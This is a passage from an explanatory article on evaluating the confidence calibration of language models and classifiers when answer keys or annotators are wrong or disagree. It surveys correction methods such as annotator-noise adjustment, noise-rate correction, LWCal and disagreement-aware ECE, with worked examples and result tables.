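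In the trivia test with the wrong label for Jimmy Connors, Meyer and colleagues also found that the grading program had rejected answers such as "Hazell" where the key had "James Hazell". Correcting these mistakes raised accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for Claude Sonnet, and substantially improved their apparent calibration. But some overconfidence was real. When the researchers checked individual claims in biographies, average confidence was 83% on the false claims and 92% on the true ones, though the 83% is rough because there were only five false claims.

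Grading errors can also lead developers to adopt a worse way of estimating confidence. Developers often adjust a model's stated confidence with a formula fitted to graded answers, then keep the version that scores best. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* tested this with answers from two language models, graded by an exact-match program that accepts only answers matching a listed reference. Of 141 test answers that people had judged, the program rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones.

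The study compared versions by their *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect). Lower scores are better. The chosen versions scored 0.239 better than the models' unadjusted confidence when graded against the exact-match labels, but 0.103 worse when graded against the human labels.

For example, the model gave one correct answer with 100% confidence, which the adjustment lowered to 72%, so the squared errors should have been 0 and 0.08. The program marked the answer wrong, which changed the errors to 1 and 0.52 and made the adjusted confidence look better. Each such mistake favours whichever version is less confident in the answer. A system that answered only when its adjusted confidence was at least 80% would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 and 8 more wrong ones. On a fresh set of questions, the chosen version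 was only 0.017 worse by human labels, a difference that was not statistically significant, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

Making the grader more lenient causes it to accept some wrong answers. When the program accepted any answer that contained a reference answer, it wrongly rejected 19 correct answers instead of 48 but accepted two wrong ones.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, examined how well confidence measures separate right answers from wrong ones. They proved that grading errors unrelated to the confidence measure add noise to the comparison without favouring any measure, while related errors bias it. Answer length often creates such a relationship. One common measure multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so long answers look uncertain, and some graders that count overlapping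 words also mark long answers down. The measure then seems to predict mistakes when it is partly predicting length. In their tests, answer length was a competitive measure of uncertainty under these graders but came last when language models graded the answers.

### Estimating calibration from several unreliable annotators

In October 2026, Hanada and Futami proposed a way to measure calibration on yes-or-no questions when several people have labelled each item and all of them make mistakes. If an annotator has sensitivity s and false-positive rate a, the method replaces each of their labels, written as 1 or 0, with

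corrected label = (label − a) / (s − a)

This method applies the score equation to one label at a time. With s = 0.9 and a = 0.1, a "true" label becomes 1.125 and a "false" label becomes −0.125. Neither value is a valid probability, but their average is right. In the earlier example, 86% of the labels were "true" for statements with a 95% chance of being true, and 0.86 × 1.125 − 0.14 × 0.125 gives 0.95. The method then averages the corrected labels across annotators, optionally giving more weight to those whose labels are less noisy, and calculates the ECE as usual.

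The method estimates s and a without true labels. With three or more annotators, it uses Dawid and Skene's approach. With two, it uses Hui and Walter's method, which needs two populations, so it divides the items into those the model scored high and those it scored low. The model's scores don't have to be calibrated, but the estimates are unstable if the two groups contain similar shares of true positives.

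Their main theorem limits how far the estimated ECE can be from the true one. With probability at least 1 − η, the difference is no more than

Lh + B√(2(M ln 2 + ln(2/η)) / n) + d

The first term is the error from binning, where h is the width of the widest bin and L limits how quickly miscalibration changes with confidence. The second is sampling error, which depends on the number of bins M and the number of items n. B is the weighted average of 1/(s − a) across annotators, so annotators who barely distinguish true from false make the estimate much less precise. The last term, d, comes from errors in the estimates of s and a. Nobody knows how large those errors are, so an evaluator can't calculate a confidence interval from the theorem.

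The limit is also loose. In one simulation with ten bins, 4,000 items and three annotators who each had s − a = 0.76, the sampling term alone allowed an error of almost 10 points at 95% probability. The actual error averaged 2.0 points for a perfectly calibrated predictor and less than 0.8 points for two miscalibrated ones.

Hanada and Futami then tested *recalibration*, which adjusts a model's probabilities to fit a set of labels. They used four datasets, on subjects such as income and credit default, and simulated annotators who made random mistakes. The table shows the ECE against the original labels, in percentage points, for a method that adjusts the probabilities bin by bin.

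| Dataset | Before recalibration | Fitted to the annotators' average | Fitted to corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| CreditDefault | 8.4 | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| HMDA | 6.4 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| MEPS | 10.7 | 10.6 | 2.4 |

Fitting to the annotators' average made calibration worse in 11 of 12 comparisons, and fitting to corrected labels improved it in 11 of 12. These counts include results from two other recalibration methods.

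The simulated annotators made the kind of mistakes the method assumes, so Hanada and Futami also used real human labels for pictures of animals and vehicles. Recalibrating a classifier towards the average of three people's answers reduced the ECE measured against those answers from 2.8 to 0.45 points, but increased the ECE measured against the pictures' original labels. Recalibrating towards the corrected labels increased the first ECE and reduced the second. An evaluator who had only the three people's answers would have preferred the version with worse calibration.

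The method assumes that, for a given true answer, an annotator's error rates don't depend on how confident the model is. This is often false, because items that are easy for the model are often easy for people too. Suppose annotators mislabel 10% of items overall but only 4% of those on which a calibrated model is 95% confident. About 91% of those items will then have the label the model predicts. Correcting for a 10% error rate gives an estimated accuracy of 102%, so the calibrated model looks seven points underconfident.

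### Correcting with an average noise rate

Many datasets have only one label per item. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* shows that an evaluator can still correct the ECE if they know the average rate of wrong labels in each bin. They don't need to know which labels are wrong. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other k − 1 classes, the score equation becomes

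estimated accuracy = (measured accuracy − ε/(k − 1)) / (1 − ε − ε/(k − 1))

The evaluator puts this estimate in place of measured accuracy in each bin.

The thesis applied the correction to *temperature scaling*, a common recalibration method that divides a model's output scores by a single number. A higher number makes the model less confident. Wrong labels make the model look overconfident, so temperature scaling lowers its confidence too much. The table shows the calibration error, in percentage points, of one image classifier on three sets of medical images. A fifth of the labels used for recalibration were wrong, and the researchers knew the noise rate.

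| Dataset | No recalibration | Wrong labels ignored | Wrong labels corrected for | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.6 | 11.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Skin lesions | 3.5 | 18.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Colon tissue | 11.5 | 13.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Recalibrating with the uncorrected labels was worse than leaving the model alone in every case.

The correction depends on knowing the noise pattern accurately. When the researchers estimated that pattern from the chest X-ray labels, the method failed because more than 60% of the images belong to one class. With 5% of the labels wrong, the corrected version had an error of 12.8 points, compared with 5.9 when they ignored the noise and 4.3 when they used the true noise pattern.

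This approach needs fewer labels than the one from Hanada and Futami, but it requires an estimate of the noise rate. Experts could estimate it by checking a random sample of labels in each confidence bin, which would also show whether the rate changes with confidence. The formula also assumes that wrong labels are spread evenly over the other options, so the corrected accuracy will be too high if the model makes the same mistakes as the answer key.

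### Giving less weight to labels the model contradicts

Another approach uses the model's own predictions to decide which labels to trust. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *LWCAL*, recalibrate a classifier with labels of unknown quality and give each label a weight. They first calculate its loss, ℓ = −log(the probability the model gave to that label), which is large when the model strongly disagrees with the label. The weight is

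w = σ(−(ℓ − m) / (1.4826 × s))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, m is the median loss, and s here measures how widely the losses vary. No weight can fall below 0.05. The method then fits a curve from the model's original probabilities to the weighted labels, with the condition that a higher original probability never leads to a lower adjusted one.

Liu and colleagues tested this on nine small datasets. They corrupted the training and recalibration labels but kept the test labels clean. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

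| Wrong labels | No recalibration | Ordinary recalibration | LWCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.8 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 19.7 | 15.1 | 7.4 |
| 30% | 21.2 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| 40% | 18.5 | 16.6 | 19.8 |

LWCal helped considerably when up to 30% of the labels were wrong, but at 40% it was worse than doing nothing. It also raised the ECE on an artificial dataset where most variables carried little information, which made the model's disagreement with a label a poor sign of error. A second version returns gradually to the model's original probabilities when more than 29% of the labels contradict its predictions.

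The experiment may have suited the method. A classifier trained on randomly flipped labels tends to give probabilities too close to 50%, for the same reason that flipped test labels pull measured frequencies towards 50%. Ignoring the labels that contradict the classifier makes its probabilities more extreme, which counteracts this tendency.

For an overconfident model, this would make matters worse. Suppose a model is 95% confident on 100 items and right on 80, and all the labels are sound. Say m = 0.2 and 1.4826 × s = 0.3. Each label that agrees with the model then gets a weight of about 0.62, and each label that contradicts it gets the minimum of 0.05. The weighted accuracy is

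(80 × 0.62) / (80 × 0.62 + 20 × 0.05) = 98%

The model is 15 points overconfident, but the method would raise its confidence to about 98%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a large loss can come from either a wrong label or a hard example. Without clean test labels, an evaluator could not tell whether LWCal had helped.

### When informed people disagree

The methods above assume that each item has one right answer, but annotators may reasonably interpret an item differently, as those in Chew and colleagues' study seemed to. If 60% of people choose one answer and 40% another, an answer key built by majority vote records only the first. A model that gives the first answer 60% confidence could match this split exactly and still look badly underconfident.

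*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An ideal model would predict the exact share of people who choose each answer. Its top choice would always match the majority, so its accuracy would be 100%, but its average confidence would be only 75% because people disagree, giving it an ECE of 25 points. RoBERTa, a real language model with 74% accuracy, had an ECE of only 14 points.

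Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the model's probabilities with people's answers on each question. One of their measures adds up the absolute differences and halves the total to give a distance. If a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 90%, 10% and 0%, and people choose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, the distance is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3. Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 14 to 3 points but reduced its average distance from people's answers only from 0.26 to 0.22. Most of the apparent improvement came from matching the model's average confidence to its accuracy on the majority labels.

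In reply, *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo et al., 2026) keeps ECE but scores each prediction against the answer of a randomly chosen annotator instead of the majority answer. A model that is 60% confident in an answer that 60% of people give is then perfectly calibrated. In an artificial example where annotators split 70–30 on some items, temperature scaling fitted to majority labels reduced the majority-label ECE from 3.3 to 1.1 points but raised the random-annotator ECE from 6.3 to 9.6.

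The remedy can work with only one label per picture. Tao and colleagues tested temperature scaling on a set of small pictures with about 51 labels each. It left an error of 4.3 points when they fitted it to majority votes, but 1.5 when they used either all the labels or one randomly chosen label per picture. One person's answer is weak evidence about a single picture, but across thousands of pictures these answers preserve the overall amount of disagreement, which a majority vote removes.

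The new ECE still can't show whether a model's confidence matches how much people agree on each question. Suppose people agree unanimously on half of the questions and split evenly on the rest. A model that always gives a majority or tied answer with 75% confidence will have an ECE of zero, although its confidence differs from the level of agreement by 25 points on every question. The distance that Baan and colleagues use would detect this error.

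*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperature scaling fitted to single labels with a version fitted to the full spread of human answers. The version fitted to the full spread had a better Brier score in all nine tests, by an average of 0.079 on language tasks and 0.003 on pictures. These averages probably exaggerate the general difference between language and pictures, because the makers of the language dataset ChaosNLI chose questions on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Dogah also fitted the two versions to different sets of items, so some of the improvement may come from the items rather than the labels. Tao and colleagues split ChaosNLI into calibration and test halves and still found a large effect. For one model, the error was 10.6 points after fitting to majority labels and 2.8 after fitting to one random label per question.

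Measuring agreement on individual questions takes many more labels. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026), a study of how severe people judge cyberbullying to be, notes that even a model that perfectly predicted the split among all annotators couldn't match the split in a sample of five. If opinion is divided 70–30, the split among five random people will differ from it by 17 points on average. A model can therefore look wrong because the sample was small.

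Current models' stated confidence may be a poor guide to how much people disagree about a label. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) compared six models' confidence with the spread of five people's politeness ratings for each of 498 requests. No correlation was stronger than 0.14, and the only statistically significant ones were positive, meaning that confidence was slightly higher where people disagreed more.

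Whether a model's confidence should match a single verdict or the spread of opinion depends on the question. If 60% of people believe a popular myth, a truthful model shouldn't give it a 60% chance of being true. But if the question is whether a request sounds polite, people's judgments may be all there is to predict. It's less clear which approach suits medical images. Tao and colleagues treat disagreement between dermatologists about whether a skin lesion is malignant as part of the right answer, but a biopsy could show that some of them were wrong. Hanada and Futami's method would treat the same disagreement as error. An evaluator could avoid choosing by asking the model both how likely the lesion is to be malignant and what share of dermatologists would call it malignant, then scoring the first answer against biopsies and the second against dermatologists' answers.
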